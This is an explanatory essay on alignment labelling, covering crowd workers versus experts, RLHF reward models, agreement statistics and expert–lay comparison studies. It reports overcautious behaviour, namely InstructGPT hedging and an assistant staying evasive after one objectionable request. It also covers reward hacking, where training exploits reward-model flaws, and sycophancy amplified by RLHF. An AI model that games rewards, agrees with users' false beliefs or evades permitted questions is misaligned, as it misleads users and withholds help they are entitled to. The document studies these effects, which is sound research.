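# Who can label alignment data: subject-matter experts, crowd workers and the shortage of expert judgment

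## What alignment labels are and who has made them

Companies that build AI chatbots first train a language model to predict text from a large collection of human writing. This makes the model fluent, but it also reproduces whatever the collection contained, including bad advice. The developers then use judgments of the model's answers to train it to give the answers people want. This second stage is a large part of what researchers call alignment. Alignment labels are human or machine judgments of a model's answers, used to train or test how the model should behave, and anyone who supplies them is a labeller. In the best-documented early projects, the labellers were crowd workers, people from a large general pool who needed no qualification in the subject they judged. Subject-matter experts ("experts" for short) are people with professional training or experience in the subject. Whether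 medicine, law and advanced science need experts, or crowd workers can label answers in those fields too, matters for both cost and safety.

A labeller might have to compare two chatbot answers to a nurse's question about how far to cut the dose of an antibiotic for a patient whose kidneys are failing. One answer is fluent and well organised but gets one number wrong, while the other is correct but clumsy and full of hedges. A hospital pharmacist could tell which is better, but a labeller without that training has little to go on except how the two answers read.

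*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) documents a similar case on a much safer subject. It describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant on crowd workers' choices. One test question asked how US presidential elections work and came with two human-written answers. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other explained the Electoral College at length but gave 270 as the total number of electors (there are 538; 270 is the number a candidate needs to win). A scoring model that had learned from the crowd workers' choices rated the wrong answer far above the honest one. It made three such confident errors on that test, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The paper notes that the scoring model had trained only on machine-written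 answers, which may explain part of the failure. Still, anyone with a browser can check the number of electors, while far fewer people can check a dose.

### From label to trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought human judgments into mainstream chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes, step by step, how the method was used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

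The process starts with prompts, the questions and instructions that people type. OpenAI took most of them from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model, and had labellers write the rest. For each prompt, the model produced four to nine answers, and a labeller ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a single ranking yields many preference labels (records of which of two or more answers is better).

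When several labellers judge the same answers, someone has to combine their verdicts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists this aggregation as a separate step and gives majority rule as one way to do it. OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, so one person's mistake usually went into the training data without a second opinion.

The labels then train a reward model. This is a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r, as a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Training ties the numbers to the labels through a simple formula:

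P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices. The formula has no term for truth, so if labellers reliably pick the fluent answer with the wrong dose, a high score for that answer correctly predicts their choices.

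The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the answers drifted far from those the model would have given before this step, because a model trained too hard to raise a score ends up exploiting the score's flaws. Bai and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their labels into two halves, training a reward model on each, and then training a language model against one reward model while checking it with the other. The two reward models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress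 was not real.

The reward model thus generalises from a limited number of human choices to answers that no person will read, and it reproduces the labellers' habits. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, and suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. Anthropic's assistant would stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The company's later paper *Constitutional AI* traces this to crowd workers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful inputs.

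Direct preference optimisation, an increasingly popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the preference labels, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### What each kind of label asks of the labeller

To give a preference label, a labeller only has to recognise which of the answers on the screen is better. They don't need to know what a perfect answer looks like or give reasons. This makes the format cheap and quick, and Bai and colleagues chose their tasks to suit it. They expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules, so they looked for tasks "as intuitive and familiar as possible", unlike the dosing question.

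Written demonstrations require more of the labeller, who has to write the answer the model should have given. For the dosing question, that means knowing the dose. A demonstration is not strictly an alignment label, since it doesn't judge anything, but the same contractors supplied both kinds of data to OpenAI, which trained the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts before any comparisons came in. The two kinds of data can overlap. Late in Anthropic's project, some workers could edit one of the model's answers, and the researchers stored the pair as a preference for the edited version over the original.

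Safety labels record judgments about harm, often as a yes or no. OpenAI's labellers marked whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, encouraged violence or self-harm, or gave harmful advice. A careful reader can judge most of these from the text alone, but harmful advice is an exception because a wrong dose doesn't look harmful to someone who doesn't know the right one. OpenAI had earlier asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. Anthropic instead had workers try to provoke the model into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two replies.

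A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, for grading an answer. For the dosing question, it might award five points for the correct reduced dose and two for advice to recheck the patient's kidney function, and deduct five for a drug the patient should not have. Writing the list is the hardest part. Another person can then apply it, or an LLM judge can, which is a language model that labels or grades another model's answers. One hour of a specialist's time may therefore be enough for grading a great many answers, provided the specialist anticipated what could go wrong in them.

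### How researchers measure agreement

When nobody has an answer key, researchers often fall back on asking whether labellers agree with each other. The plain percentage of agreement can flatter them, since two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two labellers each read the same 100 answers to dosing questions and mark every one safe or unsafe:

| | Labeller 2: safe | Labeller 2: unsafe | Total |
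|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeller 1: safe** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Labeller 1: unsafe** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, or 80%. But each of them says "safe" 80% of the time. If they did so at random, they would both say "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both say "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by luck alone. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they actually covered:

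kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The 0.38 describes this pair better than the 80% does, because of the 30 answers that at least one of them thought unsafe, they agreed on only ten. (This version, Cohen's kappa, is for two labellers; Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha deal with larger groups.)

Kappa measures only how much labellers agree with each other, so two who share the same false belief about antibiotics can score a perfect 1. Coyne argues that high agreement is a sensible goal when labellers are identifying a fact or applying the designers' wishes, but not when their job is to represent a divided public.

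### Who the labellers were in 2022

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic chose its labellers in 2022 for what they knew about a subject.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues screened them on how closely they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts, and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and six out of seven for the written replies. The screening was a serious test of tact and agreement with the researchers, but it didn't test knowledge of medicine, law or any other field, so these contractors count as crowd workers.

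Nineteen of the labelers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. They were well educated, and 37% had a master's degree, though none had a doctorate. The survey did not cover what they had studied.

Pairs of these labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this high for such a complex task, and noted that researchers on an earlier text-summarisation project had agreed at about the same rate, 73%. A second group from the same suppliers agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, even though its members had not been screened.

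OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. That rule is reasonable, but it works only when labellers notice that they lack it, and a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose gives them no reason to notice. The priorities during training did not help either, because OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order for its final evaluations, where the instructions listed medical and legal advice, therapy and loan applications as high-stakes areas in which labellers should not prefer a more helpful answer at the expense of truth or safety. Specialist advice was probably a small part of the traffic, though, since nearly half of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text of some sort and another 11% asked it to brainstorm.

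Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", not to human values in any broader sense. That group included the contractors who labelled the data, the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled borderline cases, and the OpenAI customers whose prompts determined what there was to judge. Those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these were the right people to ask, but they did offer some evidence that the 'preferences' were not just those of a few individuals. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. But all the labellers came through the same suppliers and passed the same screening test,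 so this is little evidence of how a pharmacist, for example, would have chosen.

Anthropic gave its crowd workers less direction. Bai and colleagues let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They invited US workers with a "Masters" qualification (a mark of standing on the platform, not a degree) from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that about 20 of them were producing about 80% of the data. The researchers then judged those 20 mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, and did not check whether they chose the right answers. They conjectured that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge well, and hoped that the number and diversity of labels would make up for the lack of careful filtering. The regular team had about 30 people, half of them from Upwork. Of the 28 who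 answered a survey, four had a graduate or professional degree. The project produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. If each side picks the left-hand and right-hand answers equally often and there are no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% gives a kappa of about 0.26 and OpenAI's 72.6% gives about 0.45. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's measures agreement among labellers and Anthropic's measures agreement between labellers and researchers. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. This is plausible because a model that learns from thousands of choices can average out some of the carelessness in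 each.

The detailed instructions asked workers to check the model's claims and warned them in bold type against rewarding falsehoods. The researchers expected little checking, and workers did little. They often preferred answers with web links that led nowhere, which Bai and colleagues describe as among the simplest possible lies to debunk. The researchers also tried having workers review each other's conversations. Choosing between replies was harder in more sophisticated conversations, so workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. If Anthropic had filtered workers by agreement, it would have risked removing those who asked the hardest questions.

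Both projects succeeded by their own standards. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model over a hundred times its size. But these labellers were contractors from the same suppliers, and they would have rated a model that had learned to sound right about kidneys as highly as one that gave correct answers.

Since then, the questions people ask these systems have become more specialised, and developers now hire doctors, lawyers and scientists, at rates well above those for general crowd work. These experts compare answers in their own fields and increasingly write rubrics for LLM judges to apply. This solves the dosing case in principle, but it has three limits in practice. First, experts are scarce and expensive, and they sometimes disagree, so it matters how much better their labels are and for which questions. Second, labellers of any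 kind may differ from the user base, the people a particular system is built to serve. A pharmacist who knows the right dose does not necessarily know what a frightened patient needs to hear. Third, much of the material that most needs expert judgment is in patient records and client files, which a hospital or law firm often cannot send to an outside labeller.

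## What the theory of label error predicts

Anthropic's researchers hoped in 2022 that a large number of varied labels would make up for loose filtering of the workers who gave them. If enough people label each item, their votes can correct mistakes that workers make on different items, but when many workers make the same mistake on the same item (a systematic error), more votes only make the wrong label look more certain.

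### When a crowd can replace an expert

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between a right option and a wrong one. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't predict another's, the group's probability of choosing the right option rises with its size and approaches 100%.

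If three crowd workers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of items (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right on another 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With nine such workers, the majority is right on 90%. They could replace one expert who is right 90% of the time, and would cost less if the expert charged more than nine times as much per item as each worker. The number of workers needed to match this expert rises quickly as their accuracy falls toward 50%. It takes about 40 workers who are right 60% of the time, or about 160 who are right 55% of the time. Below 50%, adding workers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

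Keeping workers apart is not enough to make their judgments independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other still share evidence, concepts and distractions. For example, crowd workers who compare two answers about an antibiotic dose all read the same confidently worded paragraph and follow the same instructions, and few of them have studied pharmacology.

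Looking at one type of item at a time can restore independence, because whatever sways the workers is then the same throughout. But most people will be wrong on some of those types, so the other condition fails there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two conditions. In practice, a very large crowd is right only as often as the circumstances lead most workers to the correct answer.

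### An example with misleading items

Suppose crowd workers are right 70% of the time on ordinary items and 40% of the time on items where the wrong answer looks better, like the fluent reply with the wrong dose. A fifth of all items are of this misleading kind. Within each kind, the workers' errors are independent. One worker is then right on 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of all items. Majorities do as follows:

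| Workers voting | Right on ordinary items | Right on misleading items | Right on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 82% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 80% |

The crowd's accuracy peaks just under 82%, at 31 workers, and then falls toward 80% as the crowd grows and gets every ordinary item right and every misleading item wrong. Accuracy falls after the peak because the crowd already gets nearly all the ordinary items right, while each added worker makes it less likely to get a misleading item right by chance.

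One expert who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item is more accurate overall than a crowd of any size. The expert's advantage comes entirely from the misleading items, since a crowd of 25 does better on ordinary ones. Sending only the misleading items to the expert would be ideal, but a developer would already need to know the answers to pick them out.

Projects usually use disagreement among workers to choose which items to send to an expert. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, describe giving one expert the final say wherever non-experts disagree, and object that this adds work and relies on the expert being infallible. In the example, it would save the expert very little work, because five workers would disagree on about 85% of items. If workers were more consistent, fewer items would go to the expert, but an item that misled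 them all into the same mistake would never be sent.

Taking a majority vote between the expert and crowd workers does not help either. If an expert is right 90% of the time and two independent workers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two workers sometimes outvote the expert when the expert is right. This is a known weakness of majority voting, which gives every labeller the same weight.

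### Random flips and shared bias in a reward model

OpenAI mostly had one contractor label each comparison, so there was no vote to take. The averaging happened inside the reward model, which fits one set of scores to thousands of labels from different people. The formula that ties those scores to the labels is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. In its usual shorthand it reads

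P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

where sigmoid(x) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Careless labelling is easy to add to this. Suppose a labeller means to follow the formula but reports the opposite choice at random some of the time. If q is the share of labels that come through unflipped and d is the true difference in reward, the chance of a label for the better answer becomes

q × sigmoid(d) + (1 − q) × sigmoid(−d)

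as Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, write it in their review of earlier work. With a true difference of 1 and no flips, labellers choose the better answer 73% of the time. If they flip 20% of their labels, the figure falls to 64%, and a reward model fitted to that pair would put the difference at 0.57. With 40% flipped, it would be 0.19. The difference shrinks but keeps its sign as long as the flip rate is below one half, so the better answer still scores higher.

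For many purposes, getting the order of the answers right is enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues this for methods that generate several answers and keep the best, and proves that a model which predicts noisy labels well also recovers the true order with high probability. When flips are random, a developer can use cheap labels in place of good ones by buying more of them, and can calculate how many it needs. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so if labellers flip 20% of the time, the developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels to see the same difference as it would with labellers who never flip. At 40%, it needs 25 times as many.

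A shared taste for confident or long answers can instead make labellers favour the worse answer. Suppose the correct answer has a true advantage of 1 but is short and hesitant, and labellers' liking for confidence counts 1.5 against it. The net difference is −0.5, and sigmoid(−0.5) is about 0.38, so labellers choose the better answer only about 38% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels gives the worse answer the higher score. Collecting more labels doesn't correct the error, because it only brings the observed share closer to 38%. When two answers are equally confident and equally long, the bias cancels and the correct one still scores higher, so the same reward model may look sound on most pairs.

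Collecting more labels does not remove even a small bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider labellers whose stressful working conditions incline them towards comforting answers. If a fifth of labels come from people in that state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 percentage points. Starting from an even split, this adds about 0.12 to the comforting answer's reward relative to the alternative.

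The paper also shows how much correlation between labellers' answers can reduce the number of independent opinions. For groups of n labellers whose answers have a correlation of ρ within the group, that number is the total number of labellers divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labellers in groups of 200 are worth about 48 independent ones. Unlike a shared bias, correlation alone doesn't shift the average answer, but it does make it less precise. The paper presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF labellers.

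### Why optimisation makes a shared bias worse

In an idealised version of the reinforcement learning step, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(β × difference in reward). The optimisation pressure, β, is higher when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker.

Suppose the language model starts out giving the fluent wrong dose 20% of the time and the hesitant correct one the other 80%. The biased reward favours the wrong answer by 0.5, while a reward without the bias would favour the correct one by 1:

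| Optimisation pressure (β) | Wrong dose, biased reward | Wrong dose, unbiased reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 3% |
| 4 | 65% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97% | below 0.01% |

The labels themselves split only 62 to 38 in favour of the wrong answer. Strong optimisation turns that lean into near certainty.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this. They study sycophancy, meaning here agreement with a user's false belief, but their first theorem covers any measurable flaw. Training makes a flaw more common exactly when the flaw correlates with higher exponentially weighted reward among the original model's answers. If that model almost never gives a flawed answer to some question, there is little for training to amplify.

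To see how often reward models favour the flaw, they took factual questions with a user's mistaken view added, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Where the reward favoured agreement, drawing more candidates produced sycophantic answers more often, while on the other prompts it produced them less often. The experiment supports the account of what optimisation does, but it is weaker evidence about labellers because it did not trace the reward models' faults back to the people who labelled their training data.

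One of their explanations for the bias does concern expertise. A labeller who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it. They conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, which was Anthropic's usual arrangement in 2022. A pharmacist would be less likely to share a false belief about doses. The other explanation they give is that agreement feels supportive, and that would apply to a pharmacist just as much.

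In their analysis, a minority of clear judgments can also outweigh a majority of weak ones. Under mild optimisation, the result depends on the average of the log-odds, which grow steeply as a preference approaches unanimity. Suppose labellers prefer the wrong answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth its error is obvious and they reject it 98 to 2. The average then slightly favours the correct answers. So labellers who are wrong on most pairs can still produce a usable reward if nearly all of them see the error on some of the others.

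Reinforcement learning researchers call exploiting such faults reward hacking. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes it as optimising for spurious correlations in the reward model instead of learning the intended behaviour. Anthropic compared two reward models trained on separate halves of the labels, a check that can catch quirks that only one of the two has. It would miss a preference for confident answers present in both halves, because both scores would rise together.

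### Estimating who is reliable

It makes sense to give better labellers more weight, but someone first has to identify them. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to do this in 1979 without an answer key. Their method requires several labellers to judge the same items.

McCluskey and colleagues set out the steps. The procedure starts by taking the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth. It then builds a table for each labeller showing how often they chose each option when the guess was right about the item, or in other words, how often they said "safe" when the presumed answer was "safe" and how often when it was "unsafe". With these tables it recalculates the probability of each answer:

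P(answer j is true, given the labels) ∝ P(j) × the product, over labellers, of P(this labeller's choice if j is true)

The new probabilities give new tables, which give new probabilities, until nothing changes.

The method can overrule the majority on the panel of one expert and two workers. Suppose it has correctly estimated their accuracies at 90%, 70% and 70%, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the two workers disagree with the expert. The odds in the expert's favour are 9 × (3/7)², or about 1.65, so the expert is probably right (62%). If a third worker with the same accuracy sides with the other two, the odds fall to 0.71 and the workers' answer becomes more likely.

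Dawid-Skene can be a worthwhile improvement on majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre labellers and three labels per item. Dawid-Skene recovered the right label 88.7% of the time, against 85.4% for majority vote. When labellers made different errors depending on the true answer, the gap widened to 88.1% against 79.4%, because Dawid-Skene estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, which majority vote cannot do. However, McCluskey and colleagues found that this kind of estimation had no major effect for many combinations of crowd size, expertise and number of options.

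Weighting labellers by their estimated accuracy fails when most of them share a mistake. Suppose seven crowd workers and three pharmacists label the same 100 items. The workers all label the same 80 correctly and make the same mistake on the other 20, while the pharmacists label all 100 correctly. The method starts from the majority verdict, which matches the workers' labels on every item. The first round therefore counts the pharmacists' correct labels on those 20 items as errors, and estimates the workers' accuracy at 100% and the pharmacists' at 80%. The next round gives the workers more weight, so the 20 wrong labels never change.

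*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a more elaborate model, GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty as well as each labeller's ability. But GLAD does not solve this problem, because when seven out of ten people agree on an item, their labels look the same whether they are right or share a misconception.

Hosseini and colleagues' method learns a reward model together with a trust value for each labeller. The trust value can go negative, so that the labels of someone who is consistently wrong count in reverse. But reversing every reward and every trust value at once predicts exactly the same labels, so only the majority of labellers can determine which version the method learns. In simulations with three reliable labellers and one who consistently favoured the worse option, the method found the right ranking in all 200 runs. With one reliable labeller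 and three who consistently favoured the worse option, it got the ranking backwards in all 200. These unreliable labellers were wrong about everything, which is harsher than a crowd that is wrong about a fifth of items, but on those items the crowd is in the same position. Correcting its errors requires answers from outside the crowd, which in a specialised field means answers from experts.

Dawid-Skene also assumes that every item has one true answer, which is usually reasonable for a drug dose. But the method can mistake legitimate minority disagreement about safety judgments for incompetence, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports from tests on safety ratings. Condorcet's result has the same limit because it also assumes that a correct answer exists.

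### What the theory leaves open

The case for the expert in the worked example depends on the assumption that a fifth of items are misleading. If the share were 5%, a majority vote of 13 workers would be slightly more accurate than the expert, and a vote of 25 would be right on 94% of items. Above a share of roughly 10%, no crowd of these workers would match the expert. At 40%, a crowd of 25 would be right on only 65% of items.

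No theorem determines where in this range medicine, law or chemistry falls, and the answer probably differs between a question about cold remedies and one about dosing in kidney failure. The 90% is an assumption too. Experts can share mistakes, for instance if they all learned the same outdated guideline, and those shared mistakes limit how accurate a panel of experts can be, too.

When most crowd workers give an item the same label, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether they are right or share a mistake. Finding out requires comparing the crowd's labels with those of subject-matter experts on a sample of items.

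## Experiments in which experts and lay people judge the same answers

Several research groups have asked experts and lay people (people without training in the subject) to judge the same texts, on subjects from diet advice to literary fiction. The most detailed experiment is about emotional support, where the need for experts is less obvious because most people have comforted a friend.

### Judging empathy

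In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one side describes a personal problem and the other replies with support. They drew 50 from each of four collections, including exchanges on Reddit's mental health forums and four-minute practice chats about trouble at work. People wrote all the supportive replies, so the results may not carry over exactly to how labellers judge a chatbot's replies.

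Each collection had its own questions, 21 in all. They included how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, whether the reply would make that person feel understood, and whether it was easy to read. Three experts in communication each answered every question that applied, giving 1,050 labels each and 3,150 in total. Two were senior professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Crowd workers from Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Prolific (a site that recruits people for studies) supplied 2,844 labels. Most of the crowd labels came from earlier projects, and the experts used the same questions and scales.

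The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size. If one labeller gives a 4 and another a 5, the penalty is 1, but a 1 against a 5 costs 16. Pairs of experts reached a median of 0.58 across the 21 questions. Between the experts' middle rating and the crowd's average rating, the median was 0.33. (The paper's discussion section gives 0.20, but the 21 values in its own table have a median of 0.33.)

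The crowd also gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. On the Reddit exchanges, crowd workers thought half of the replies strongly conveyed an understanding of the writer's feelings, while the experts thought only a fifth did. In 48% of the practice chats that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, though no two experts disagreed in this way.

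In one of the practice chats, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others read the reply as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or demonstrating understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave supporters credit for meaning well, whereas the experts judged what the supporters had written.

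### Why the direction of the gap matters

Averaging many crowd workers' ratings can often make up for low agreement among them, but neither averaging nor voting removes an error they share. If experts would give a reply 2 out of 5 and the workers' ratings range evenly from 1 to 3, the average of many workers will be close to 2. If the ratings range evenly from 2 to 4 instead, the average will stay close to 3 however many workers take part.

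*What Users Cannot See* (2026) shows how much averaging can recover when the errors are mostly noise. It compares lay and expert ratings of AI emotional support on three qualities, which it calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse:

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay people with each other | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

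The row for lay people uses a different statistic (an intraclass correlation), so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Still, individual lay people barely agreed with each other, but their average rating tracked the experts' ratings fairly well. On Endorse, it tracked them about as well as the experts tracked each other, though the experts didn't agree much either. Kumar and colleagues were less optimistic about averaging because, in their data, the crowd's mean rating usually agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other.

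The harm from a one-directional error depends on how the labels are used. If crowd workers rate every reply one point higher than experts would, the order of the replies stays the same and preference labels do not change. But if a developer plans to release a support chatbot once its replies average 3 out of 5, a chatbot that experts would rate at 2 now passes.

In practice, the extra point is unlikely to be the same for every reply. Generous labellers can raise the score of a reply that deserves 2 out of 5 but not one that already deserves 5, so they tend to narrow the gap between good and bad replies. Some comparisons then become nearly random. If labellers mistake dismissive replies for validating ones, as some of these workers did, a bad reply can even score higher than a good one.

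The count of 18 out of 21 is weaker evidence of generosity than it looks. Three of the questions are about faults, such as dismissing emotions, so a higher score on them is harsher. Carelessness can also raise the workers' average, because random clicks on a five-point scale average 3, which is higher than the experts' rating whenever the experts average less than 3. Carelessness explains the Reddit result less well. That question had three options, so random clicking would have produced the top rating about a third of the time, but the workers gave it half the time.

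The experts in this study are not a neutral standard either. All three co-wrote the paper, and two had worked together closely enough to read conversations in a similar way, which may have raised their agreement. They judged the replies by theories of good communication, with no answer key to check their judgments against.

### Choosing the better answer

Choosing the better of two answers is closer to the task that trains a reward model. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, an early experiment with this task, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to every question in their own field. Ten lay people per subject, recruited through Prolific, did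 the same.

The study compared everyone's choices with those of an LLM judge, GPT-4. The judge worked once from a general prompt and once from a prompt that told it to act as an expert in the field. The figures below show how often each group agreed with it:

| | General prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people (same figure in both subjects) | 80% | 76% |
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |

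With the general prompt, lay people's agreement with the judge was 16 percentage points higher than the dietitians' and 20 points higher than the psychologists'. The experts' agreement rates in the paper's abstract, 68% and 64%, come from the expert prompt, so comparing them with the lay people's 80% from the general prompt would understate the gap. The experts agreed with their colleagues 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, more often than they agreed with the judge.

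These percentages are based on very few questions. Every figure in the table is a multiple of four, as it would be if the researchers had merged each group's votes into one verdict on each of 25 questions. If so, the dietitians and the lay people differed by only four questions in how often they matched the judge. The paper reports a highly significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gap unless the test counted each person's vote separately.

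The experiment also doesn't show how often lay people and experts chose the same answer. If the lay verdict differed from the judge's on five of the 25 diet questions and the dietitians' verdict differed from it on nine, the two groups could have disagreed with each other on as few as four questions or as many as 14.

The experts' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes didn't warn about the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The LLM judge often missed problems like these. Some disagreements were about clarity rather than facts. The experts liked short, plain answers that a patient could follow, while the judge tended to treat more detail as greater clarity. Because the lay people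 only chose an overall winner, nobody knows whether they overlooked the harmful advice or noticed it and preferred the answer anyway.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect in MultiPref, a much larger dataset of comparisons labelled by both crowd workers and experts. The paper compares how often three LLM judges agreed with each group's majority. When a judge agreed with only one group, that group was the crowd 54% to 58% of the time, depending on the judge. Even the most consistent judge reversed its choice on almost a quarter of items when the two answers swapped places, and the paper counts only the items on which a judge was consistent. The more consistent judges also sided with the crowd by a smaller margin. These results support the direction of Szymanski and colleagues' finding, but a gap of 16 or 20 points is probably not typical of ordinary prompts.

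### Trained writers and general readers

Fiction produced the widest split between experts and lay people. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes, and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts, each up to 450 words long, that imitated the same famous author. One of the 28 writers had written one excerpt in each pair, and an AI model had written the other. Participants chose the better excerpt without knowing the source of either, and no writer judged their own work.

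When the models worked only from a prompt with sample passages, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers preferred the AI ones. When judging quality, trained writers had about an eighth the odds of choosing the AI excerpt as of choosing the human one. General readers had almost twice the odds of choosing the AI excerpt as of choosing the human one.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with 131 lay judges and examines the reasons people gave. By majority vote, the trained writers chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the lay judges in 44%. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and what a character's thoughts revealed. One lay judge complained about unbearably long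 sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them.

The general readers hardly agreed with each other about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. But so many of them voted that a slight shared leaning toward the AI prose still added up to a clear preference.

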